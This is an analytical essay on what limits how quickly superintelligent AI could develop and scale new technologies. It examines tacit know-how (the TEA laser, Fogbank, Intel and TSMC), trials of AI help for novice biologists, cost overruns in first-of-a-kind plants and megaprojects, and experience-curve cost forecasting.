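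A five-month trial wouldn't reveal harm that takes years to appear. Bisphosphonates, the most common osteoporosis drugs, can cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, mostly after three or more years of use. Doctors recognised the problem about ten years after the first widely used bisphosphonate went on sale. Recruiting more patients for a short trial would not have revealed it. A superintelligence might have predicted it from how the drugs slow bone renewal, but regulators would have had to decide whether to trust the prediction.

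The dam was easier to speed up because its builders wanted cool concrete and didn't care how it got cool. In the drug trial, doctors need to know about the slow process itself. Slow steps are therefore easier to get around when designers are making something than when they are finding out how it ages.

Manufacturers can also often start producing a machine without first finding out how long it will last. If a solar collector earns back its cost in one year, its maker can start production without knowing whether it will last five years or thirty, and replace the ones that fail. This works where failures are cheap and harm nobody, but it would be reckless for a reactor vessel.

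## Know-how that is not written down

A team with a sound design and the right equipment may still fail to build a working machine because it lacks know-how that nobody has written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. If building a technology takes such knowledge, an AI could read every paper on the subject and still not know how to build it.

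The sociologist Harry Collins has studied for decades how such knowledge passes between scientists. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides it into three kinds:

| Kind | Why it isn't in the manual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone could write it down, but nobody has | Which of a machine's dimensions matter |
| Somatic | It lies in bodily skill, which people acquire by practice | Balancing on a bicycle |
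| Collective | It lies in a group's practice and changes as the group does | Cycling through the traffic of a particular city |

Collins doesn't think somatic knowledge is beyond machines. Physicists can write down rules for balancing a bicycle, but riders can't apply them fast enough. A rider might be able to follow them on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, and a fast computer could presumably follow them on Earth. Collins considers collective knowledge the real obstacle. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, he argues that people can interpret social context and machines can't, because people draw on knowledge located in their society. Language models have since weakened that argument by learning a great deal from text alone about how people talk and behave.

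### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. Collins traced how the technique spread to seven British laboratories in *The TEA Set* (1974).

Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with people whose laser already worked. Talking to someone who knew all the details but had never built one didn't help.

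Part of the trouble was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article shows you have done something but gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because nobody realised they mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

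The experts were also sometimes wrong. One laboratory thought it had to machine its electrodes very precisely, and found this impossible. Meanwhile, a second laboratory filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Nearly all of this knowledge was relational. An AI with photographs of a working laser, or a good simulation of the circuit, could probably have avoided the long wire. Collins concedes that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading about it. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. So the know-how was very hard to get from papers, but skilled people could apparently discover it for themselves.

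Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but according to Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), it took about 20 years for anyone elsewhere to repeat the measurement. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) adds that the failures of American and British laboratories led to mistrust of the Russian result. Collins stresses personal contact, but he also suggests that a small addition to published reports would make experiments easier to repeat. If so, people could have written down some of the missing knowledge here too.

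### Skills that lapse

Know-how can also disappear. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research, they argue that such skills die with the people who have them unless someone trains successors. They estimated that a few dozen fully experienced American designers remained, and that the number was falling. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, had not replaced human judgement.

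The Soviet Union's effort to copy an American atomic bomb has been cited as evidence that documents aren't enough to reproduce a technology. Soviet scientists had a spy's detailed description of the bomb, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war and had to produce the nuclear material. Still, the description evidently saved much less time than one might expect.

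The American government later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish an old warhead and had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The agency knew this when the refurbishment programme began in 2000. It planned to build a new plant, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material.

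The agency did none of these things properly. The new plant opened about a year late, work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went elsewhere, and the agency put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the trouble cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby with its technicians in practice.

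The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO found terrible management in this case, rather than lost expertise. GAO does note that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the delay in the programme. But the late opening did so much damage only because the agency needed that time to relearn the process. The agency had already learned from an earlier programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

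### Copying a factory without understanding it

Chipmakers face the same problem when they move a process from a development plant to a factory. In *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, McDonald explains that most of Intel's engineers used to check only that the finished chips matched, and kept changing the process as long as the chips still matched. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed one generation of chips from that period and concluded that uncontrolled changes could limit output.

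Intel's remedy was a rule called Copy Exactly. In the recorded talk *Copy Exactly* (STVP, 2024), the executive behind the rule says all Intel's factories have the same equipment, recipe and air conditioning, and even the same paint and tiles. He admits the rule annoys engineers who want to adjust their own plant. According to Gasser, the rule raised output in three later generations of chips.

Under its Copy Exactly method, Intel duplicates a working chip factory down to the paint. This passes on relational knowledge, which could be put into words, without anyone having to do so. The paint probably makes no difference to the chips, but engineers who copy everything don't have to find out which details matter. AI could use the same method to build more factories once one works.

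TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had to transfer know-how from Taiwan to open a plant in Arizona. It announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025, saying that too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment and that TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. The company also sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training. Production began in late 2024, using a process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years. That October Rick Cassidy, who headed its American business, said that the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

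So the know-how apparently reached Arizona intact, though people carried much of it there in their heads. The case is weaker evidence of how much delay missing skills caused, because TSMC has also blamed American permits for slow construction.

### Practising, watching and copying

Someone first learned each of these skills without a teacher, so AI could in principle learn them by trial and error too. The Canadian physicists built their laser despite being told that the principle couldn't possibly work. A superintelligence might need fewer attempts than they did because it could learn more from each failure. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio have tried a modest version of this. GPT-5 worked on a standard procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments and introduced a new mechanism.

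AI might also make a lost skill unnecessary. In 2000, computer models couldn't show conclusively that a substitute for Fogbank would perform identically. By 2007, the models had improved enough for the agency to spend $23 million on developing a substitute.

Where experts still exist, AI can observe their work. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes goggles that record what an expert sees in a cleanroom, and optionally how their hands and eyes move. Software matches the recording to the steps of the written procedure. When a beginner wears the goggles, the software tracks their progress, shows them the next step and warns them about mistakes. Beginners with the goggles produced a film of the right thickness on their first attempt, while beginners with only a manual produced films far outside the target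 range or no continuous film.

The comparison covered only a few common procedures, and people can follow prompts without learning the task. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that a fair test of teaching must check whether people can still do the task without the glasses. A factory owner might not care whether workers learn, as long as the glasses keep working. The 12 scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted something similar for whole laboratories. One suggested an AI that would notice a mistake and warn everyone who later used the same procedure.

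The largest advantage may be copying. Every new technician has to learn a skill from the beginning, but a company can load one robot's skill into all its other robots. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts of a minute each. One person needs about 21 eight-hour days, while 1,000 robots that learn as much from each other's attempts as from their own need ten minutes. If each attempt takes a week because cells have to grow, the same robots need ten weeks. The robots also have to be nearly identical, because a skill learned on one may not work on another that differs from it. Intel keeps its factories nearly identical for the same reason.

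Robots' hands are the weak point. Lin and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they used people because robots couldn't carry out long, delicate and safety-critical work such as cleanroom fabrication. Robots have presumably improved since then, but the robotic laboratories of 2026 still needed people to fix their faults. Mass production can often avoid the problem by using specialised machines that repeat one movement, but this is harder when building a first working unit because many of the movements are new.

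### Trials with beginners

While robots remain clumsy, AI often has to rely on people to do physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps them. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of standard biology tasks without a teacher. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models seemed well qualified to help, as METR (2026) notes that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

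*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine task with bacteria.

| Trial | Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Growing human cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
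| Hong and colleagues | Core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Bacterial task, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the Los Alamos trial, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Pooling all their tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6 times. Beginners with AI did grow their cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step.

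The failures suggest that hands-on skill was not the main obstacle. More than half of the beginners grew cells with neither a mentor nor AI, although this task is supposed to depend on skills a mentor has to demonstrate, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Beginners did far worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and ingredients. Those were errors in knowledge that can be written down, and the much stronger models of late 2026 probably make fewer of them.

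Text may also be a poor way to teach this work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a model that took visual and audio input repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Knowing one's own equipment is relational knowledge, and a model that had been shown someone using the machine would have been more likely to give correct instructions.

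### What AI would still have to relearn

AI could probably make most relational tacit knowledge explicit if the people who have it let the AI watch and don't hide things from it. Somatic skill still takes practice, but a robot maker needs to develop it only once for each robot design, rather than for each worker. Collective knowledge is harder to judge. Models have absorbed much of it from text. Machines in a fully automated factory wouldn't need to fit in with human colleagues, but they would have to develop their own working practices.

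In the cases above, relearning took anywhere from about six months for the laser electrodes to 20 years for the sapphire measurement. Much of that time was lost to rivalry, distrust and lack of funding, which AI with access to everyone's records might avoid. Fogbank is a better guide to how long the practice itself takes. The agency allowed two years of test production to perfect a process it had run before, and the first refurbished warhead was dated about two and a half years after the new plant opened. For a technology that nobody has built, such as molecular manufacturing, AI would have no experts to watch and no working factory to copy, so it would have to acquire all the know-how by trial, only as fast as the experiments allowed.

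## Cost overruns and delays in first-of-a-kind projects

After a small prototype works, someone has to build the first full-scale plant. The plant has to run for months on a real site with parts from dozens of suppliers, whereas the prototype may have needed to run for only a few hours under its inventors' supervision. The owners spend most of the money before they know whether the plant works.

Some effects also appear only at full size. The first full-scale nuclear reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within a day of starting up in September 1944, because one of its by-products, xenon-135, absorbs neutrons. A pilot reactor in Tennessee had run for ten months without revealing the problem, because its power was too low.

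A tenth unit avoids many of these problems. By then the engineers have corrected the drawings, the suppliers have the right tools, and some of the workers have done the job before.

### Measuring an overrun

Analysts usually measure cost overrun by dividing the actual cost by the estimated cost, both adjusted for inflation, so a ratio of 2 means a 100% overrun. They measure delay from the planned completion date, and they judge a plant's performance by comparing its output with what its designers promised.

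The trap is that a project has many estimates, and they usually rise as work proceeds. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected detailed records of 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants for RAND, an American research organisation. Most of the plants used some new technology. This is how their estimates compared with what they eventually cost:

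| When the firm made the estimate | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | Overrun for a plant at that average |
|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 49% | 104% |
| After defining the project | 78% | 28% |
| With at least 30% of the engineering done | 83% | 20% |
| With the engineering nearly finished | 93% | 8% |

Someone who wanted to defend these firms could quote 8%, and a critic could quote 104%, though that figure rests on only seven estimates.

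Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who has collected records of large projects for decades, measures cost overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked his work on transport projects, arguing, among other objections, that this starting point inflates the overruns and that the budget in the construction contract is a better one. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replies that the contract budget is suitable for judging contractors, but that it doesn't show whether the people who approved a project had good information, because it is set after they decide.

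Forecasts about superintelligent AI are made at an earlier stage than any of these estimates, since nobody has designed the factories they involve. So the 104% is probably a better guide to their error than the 8%.

### Forty-four pioneer plants

New environmental and safety rules made plants more expensive, but the estimators had mostly allowed for them. Merrow and his colleagues had expected the rules to be a major cause of the underestimates, because the 1970s brought so many, but this expectation was "almost completely wrong". Inflation, new rules, strikes, bad weather and changes in the plants' intended size or products together explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The table above excludes the effects of these factors.

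Most of the remaining error depended on how much of the plant was new and how much the firm knew about it when it made the estimate. Merrow and colleagues fitted this equation to 106 estimates for 40 of the plants:

estimate / actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.00111C − dP

N is the percentage of the cost spent on technology never before used commercially. I is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development. S is the number of processing steps, and C is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate included. P describes how complete the design and site studies were, from 2 (complete) to 8 (hardly begun). The multiplier d is 0.0401 if the firm had already demonstrated the process near commercial scale, and 0.0636 if not.

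One example would be a plant with six steps and moderate trouble with impurities (I = 3), where new technology accounts for half the cost and the estimate included one of the three minor items.

| State of the project | Estimate / actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Early design (P = 6), process not yet demonstrated | 0.50 | 100% |
| Early design, process demonstrated | 0.64 | 57% |
| Complete design (P = 2), process demonstrated | 0.80 | 25% |
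| The same, but with no new technology or impurities | 1.01 | none |

Superintelligent AI could presumably finish the drawings much sooner, which would remove a good part of the error in the cost estimate. It would still have to drill for soil samples and run the demonstration plant. Even with both done, the new technology and its impurities account for an overrun of about a quarter.

However, the equation predicts how far a project's cost will exceed its estimate, not how much of that cost is avoidable. Completing the design before estimating raises the estimate towards the true cost, but it lowers the true cost only if it prevents wasted work, such as tearing out pipes that don't fit.

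Many of the plants also worked badly. Between the seventh and twelfth months after start-up, they averaged 72% of their design output, and nearly a quarter produced less than half. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%. Each new step lowered output by about ten percentage points, whether it was cheap or expensive, presumably because the steps were linked and one failure could stop the whole line. Plants that handled solids averaged 49%. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understood the flow of solids much less well than the flow of liquids and gases.

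To size each piece of equipment, designers need equations for the heat and material that enter and leave every step. They can take these from an earlier plant or calculate them from theory. The same study found that, all else equal, a plant whose designers took none of the equations from earlier plants produced 33 percentage points less than one whose designers took all of them from earlier plants. Engineers in the 1970s had weak computers, so the shortfall should be smaller now, and a superintelligence might shrink it much further.

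The equations explain 83% of the variation in cost error and 90% of the variation in output. These results are strong for their kind, but the equations would probably do less well on new plants because Merrow and colleagues chose their variables from a long list after looking at the data.

In the same records, research and development took an average of 25 months, project definition 14, engineering 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. If AI cut the first three stages to zero, the total would fall from 90 months to 31, making the project 2.9 times faster. The real gain would be smaller, because research included pilot plants and construction often began before engineering was finished.

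### Overruns without new technology

Flyvbjerg's database is far larger, but it sorts projects by type instead of by novelty. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types, measured from the final decision to invest. A selection:

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share of projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
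| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Railways and dams also run over budget, and they are old technologies, so novelty can't fully explain cost overruns. Flyvbjerg's newest explanation is that solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines consist of one basic unit repeated many times, while a dam or a reactor is largely designed for its site. Projects of those four types ran 12% over budget on average, and all other projects averaged 54%.

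That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. There is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues labelled four project types as modular after ranking all the types by overrun, and the four they chose had the smallest overruns. More than half of the projects in the other group are computer projects, and without them that group's average overrun falls to about 33%. It is still plausible that modularity reduces overruns, because an error in a solar panel turns up in the first panel, before anyone has installed the other hundred thousand.

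His older work attributes overruns and delays to people's judgment and incentives. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* covers biases such as uniqueness bias, the belief that one's own project is too unusual to learn from others. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) gives the two causes he stresses most. Planners may honestly expect things to go better than they usually do, or they may deliberately understate the cost to compete for scarce funds. His remedy is to base estimates on what similar projects actually cost. An AI with access to the records could do this in minutes, though a sponsor who wanted a low figure might not ask it to.

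Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that large projects are too complicated for a simple choice between error and lying. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, add that the case for over-optimism rests on methodological artefacts. The RAND results partly support them, because private firms spending their own money also made large errors, and technical facts predicted most of those errors. But Merrow and colleagues also suspected that estimates become optimistic when a project's details are vague, so the two accounts overlap.

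*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can arise even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose 100 possible projects would each cost €100 million. Half of the estimates are €80 million and half are €120 million, so they are right on average. If a government approves only the projects estimated at less than €100 million, every project it builds will run 25% over budget.

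A superintelligent AI that generates a million designs and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost will tend to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. It could correct for this only if it knew roughly how large its errors were, and for a new technology it would have few finished projects to learn that from.

Energy projects, which include several new technologies, show a similar pattern. In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues at Boston University found that the average energy project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants averaged an overrun of 102.5%, and the team also found higher risks for hydrogen and carbon capture. According to Power Magazine, the study covered 662 projects in 83 countries, with total costs of $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion. That total overrun of about 67% is well above the 40% average per project, so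 the more expensive projects must have had larger percentage overruns. Paul Day, writing for Air Quality News, reports that the risk was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts, roughly the size of one very large reactor.

### Four projects

| Project | Planned cost | Final or latest cost | Planned start | Actual or latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | $5.0 billion | $9.7 billion | 2014 | 2021 |
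| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | about €5 billion | about €25 billion | 2016 | 2034 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, reactors in Georgia, USA | $14 billion | about $35 billion | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Olkiluoto 3, a reactor in Finland | about €3 billion | about €11 billion | 2009 | 2023 |

The telescope's planned figures date from 2009, when NASA formally committed to a budget. In the late 1990s, NASA had hoped to launch it in 2007 for about $1 billion. The final cost was about twice the 2009 budget but nearly ten times that early figure. A 2010 review blamed budgeting and management more than technology, since NASA had left out known costs and kept too little in reserve. Later, technicians cleaned valves with the wrong solvent, a wiring mistake damaged other parts, and fasteners came loose from the sunshield's cover during a vibration test. A second review, in 2018, found that such human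 errors had added about $600 million and 18 months to the project. The sunshield, a tennis-court-sized stack of thin sheets that no one had built before, also took much longer to fold and unfold than planned.

ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006, before the design was complete. They contribute mostly parts rather than money, so the total cost is unclear, and factories on three continents have to make pieces that fit together. Some sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with edges too uneven to weld, and cooling pipes had cracked from corrosion. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped welding on the vessel until the project answered its questions, some of them about radiation shielding. Under a plan announced in 2024, ITER would start research operations in 2034 but would not run on its full deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039.

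The Vogtle reactors were the first of their design in the United States, though four in China started up earlier. Construction began before the detailed design was finished. New rules about aircraft crashes forced a redesign of the outer building, and work on the foundations stopped for months because the steel reinforcement didn't match the licensed drawings. A factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with faults. Westinghouse, the reactors' supplier, went bankrupt in 2017. Workers later had to redo much of the electrical cabling, and during start-up engineers found pipes that vibrated too much.

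At Olkiluoto, too, construction began before the detailed design was finished. The concrete in the base was more porous than specified, and many subcontractors had never worked on a nuclear plant. The Finnish regulator and the builders took years to agree on the computerised control system. A vibrating pipe caused further delay, and in 2022, after the reactor had supplied electricity, inspectors found cracks in its main water pumps.

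### Which causes better thinking could remove

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) provide the most detailed evidence for sorting such causes in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They studied why American reactors, including later units of the same design, became more expensive, so their figures measure rising costs rather than missed budgets. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987, even though the reactor they modelled stayed the same.

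They then examined why the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, rose from 1976 to 2017. Changes in design and engineering practice caused roughly 30% of the increase. Interruptions by safety staff and inspectors caused about another 30%. The remaining 40% or so came from worsening performance on site, for reasons such as poor morale and missing tools. These shares depend on the team's judgement about what caused each change, and safety rules probably contributed to all three.

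With the four projects in mind, the causes fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better thinking could remove them | Unfinished design, costs left out of the budget, rework, crews waiting for each other |
| Only building or running the machine reveals them | Vibrating pipes, cracked pumps, a sunshield that is slow to fold |
| Law and permits set them | Licence reviews, inspections, new rules in mid-construction |

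Poor coordination alone can waste much of the labour on a construction project. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a survey in which craft workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, got in each other's way or had clashing schedules. With perfect planning, they could in principle have done the same work in a quarter of the hours. No real site could achieve that, since people need breaks and deliveries go wrong, but AI that tracked every part and every crew might come fairly close.

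Owners start building from unfinished drawings because waiting another two years for the engineers is expensive. If AI cut the engineering to a week, they could wait for finished drawings.

Some items in the table are harder to classify than they seem. A vibrating pipe belongs in the second group only if nobody could have predicted the vibration, and better simulation would move some of these faults into the first group. Rework can have a legal cause, as when a regulator changes a rule and crews have to replace what they have just installed.

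Suppose the first group causes half of an overrun, which may be too high or too low. Olkiluoto 3's owner signed the contract in December 2003 and expected power about five and a half years later, but it took more than 19 years. Removing half of the overrun would reduce the cost from €11 billion to €7 billion, still more than twice the planned cost, and the time to about 12 years. Removing all of it would still leave the planned five and a half years, and AI would have to change how people build reactors to go faster than that.

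The calculation is more reliable for cost than for time, because only delays on the critical path delay completion. If the builders spend three years correcting welds while the regulator spends the same three years reviewing the control system, perfect welds would not get the project finished any sooner.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that automated construction and better management would cut the cost of the containment building by 34% from its 2017 level, and that stronger materials would cut it by 37%. Neither would return the cost to its 1976 level, because the newer design uses much more steel and concrete. They considered only techniques that existed or were nearly available in 2020, so superintelligent AI could presumably do better, perhaps with a design that needs no containment building.

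### Permits

Overrun figures leave out much of the time that permits take, because they usually measure from the owner's decision to build. Vogtle's owners applied for their licence to build and operate the new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Those four years were part of the original plan, so they don't count as delay.

Much of the work of licensing is reading and writing, which AI could speed up for both applicants and regulators. A regulator could check a safety analysis in hours if it trusted the software. Other steps take a fixed amount of time. American applicants need at least a year of weather measurements from the site, and the law gives the public time to object. Governments can shorten these periods, as they did for vaccines, but AI companies can't.

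Permits also matter less for some technologies than for others. The companies building the chemical plants Merrow studied were not much surprised by the new rules of the 1970s, and a factory on the Moon would not face local reviews such as traffic studies. Reactors are close to the worst case, because their failures can harm people far away.

### Fast first builds

Some first builds were extremely fast:

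| Project | Time | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Empire State Building, 1930–31 | 13 months | Its height |
| Hanford's first reactor, 1943–44 | about a year | The technology itself |
| Shippingport, the first large American civilian nuclear plant, 1954–57 | 39 months | Civilian use of a type developed for ships |
| Hornsdale battery, Australia, 2017 | under 100 days | Its size |
| xAI's Colossus computing centre in Memphis, 2024 | 122 days | Its size |

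Most of these projects used proven parts in larger quantities than before. Workers had been riveting steel frames for decades when they built the Empire State Building. The Hornsdale battery consists of units that Tesla already made, and xAI filled an existing building with 100,000 chips of a kind Nvidia was already selling. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went up in less than a year, made a car that another factory was already producing. These cases show that large projects can go fast, but they provide little evidence about how fast projects that depend on new technology can go.

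Hanford is the real exception. Less than two years after the first small reactor ran in Chicago, builders there completed one dozens of times more powerful than any before it. They had almost unlimited money, first claim on materials and no outside regulator. The government also accepted risks that few would accept today, and it is still paying to clean up the site's radioactive waste.

Good engineering mattered too. The physicists' design called for 1,500 fuel tubes, but engineers from DuPont, which built the reactor, insisted on room for about 500 more in case something went wrong. When the xenon appeared, the operators fueled the extra tubes, which gave the reactor enough power to overcome it. The physicist John Wheeler had already worried that some by-product might absorb neutrons, but nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 does so.

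## How costs fall as more units are made

A first plant that works may still be far too expensive to copy in large numbers. Later units usually cost less, and in 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a formula for how much less:

Cₙ = C₁ n^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and b a constant that differs between products. Wright's law implies that unit cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. That percentage, the learning rate, equals 1 − 2^(−b). The aeroplanes Wright studied became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, which corresponds to b = 0.32.

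If the cost per unit falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles, a tenfold fall takes 10.3 doublings, or about 1,300 times the initial output. Early doublings are easier because they require fewer units, which helps a new technology. Engineers who have built one machine need to build about 1,300, while an industry that has already made a million needs to make 1.3 billion.

Wright was describing one model of plane built in one factory. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Analysts now apply his law to whole industries whose designs keep changing, and to machines that don't exist yet, such as commercial fusion plants. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of plants built after the first.

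The learning rate varies enormously. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b for 51 products, and a selection of their figures gives these learning rates:

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Growth in total output needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 15 times |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 30 times |
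| Solar panels | 23% | 430 times |
| Aluminium | 13% | 70,000 times |
| Magnesium | 9% | 40 million times |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 120 trillion times |

Wind turbines will never become ten times cheaper just by making more of them. The list probably overstates how much costs generally fall as production grows, because Lafond and his colleagues started from products that had clearly improved.

### Forecasting from time or from output

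The best-known rival to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however many units people make. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these two rules and four others on 62 products, ranging from chemicals to beer. They picked a past date, fitted each rule to the data from before it, and compared the rule's forecasts with actual later costs.

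Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but only by a small margin. With any of the main rules, a ten-year forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of about three. The choice of product affected the error roughly ten times as much as the choice of rule.

The rules perform similarly because the output of most products has grown at a fairly steady rate. Suppose total output grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−mt), where t is time. Eliminating t gives Wright's law, with cost proportional to total output raised to the power −b, where b = m/g. This relationship would hold even if making more units did nothing to lower the cost. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues give m = 0.121 and g = 0.318, so b is 0.38.

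Wright's and Moore's laws give very different predictions when output suddenly grows much faster than before, which automated factories might cause. Suppose total output of solar panels grew a hundredfold in one year. With the same figures, Moore's law predicts that panels would become 11% cheaper that year, while Wright's law predicts 83%.

A short record makes any forecast worse. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how errors grow under Moore's law, and the 2017 paper extended the method to Wright's. When output grows steadily, the simplest version for both is

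expected squared error = σ² (t + t²/m)

In this formula, t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data, and σ is the size of the random yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For solar panels, σ is 0.145, so a 20-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.2 if it were based on 40 years of data, and by a factor of 4.3 if it were based on five. There are no data for a technology that nobody has built.

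The Second World War offers a way to separate the effect of output on costs from the effect of time. Military needs determined how much American factories made, and production rose steeply and then fell instead of growing steadily. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses three sets of wartime records, including unit costs for more than 500 products. At Ford, for example, monthly production of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

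Across the three sets of records, growing experience accounted for 40% to 67% of the improvement. The rest followed a time trend that didn't depend on how many units of the product a factory had made. If half of the past fall in solar prices also came from experience, a hundredfold increase in output within a year would make panels about 60% cheaper. This is a guess about a modern industry based on wartime factories, but it suggests that rapid production would lower costs a lot, though less than Wright's law predicts.

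### What makes costs fall

"Experience" in these studies is only a count of units made, and several other things tend to change as that count rises. Workers get better with practice. Larger factories spread their fixed costs over more units and make special machinery worthwhile. Firms do more research on products that sell well, and suppliers may lower their prices. Superintelligent AI would affect each of these causes differently.

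The Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship, is the classic case of learning by practice. American yards built about 2,700 of them during the Second World War. The first took 244 days to build, and the average later fell to about 42. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall in labour per ship to what workers and yards had learned from building earlier ones.

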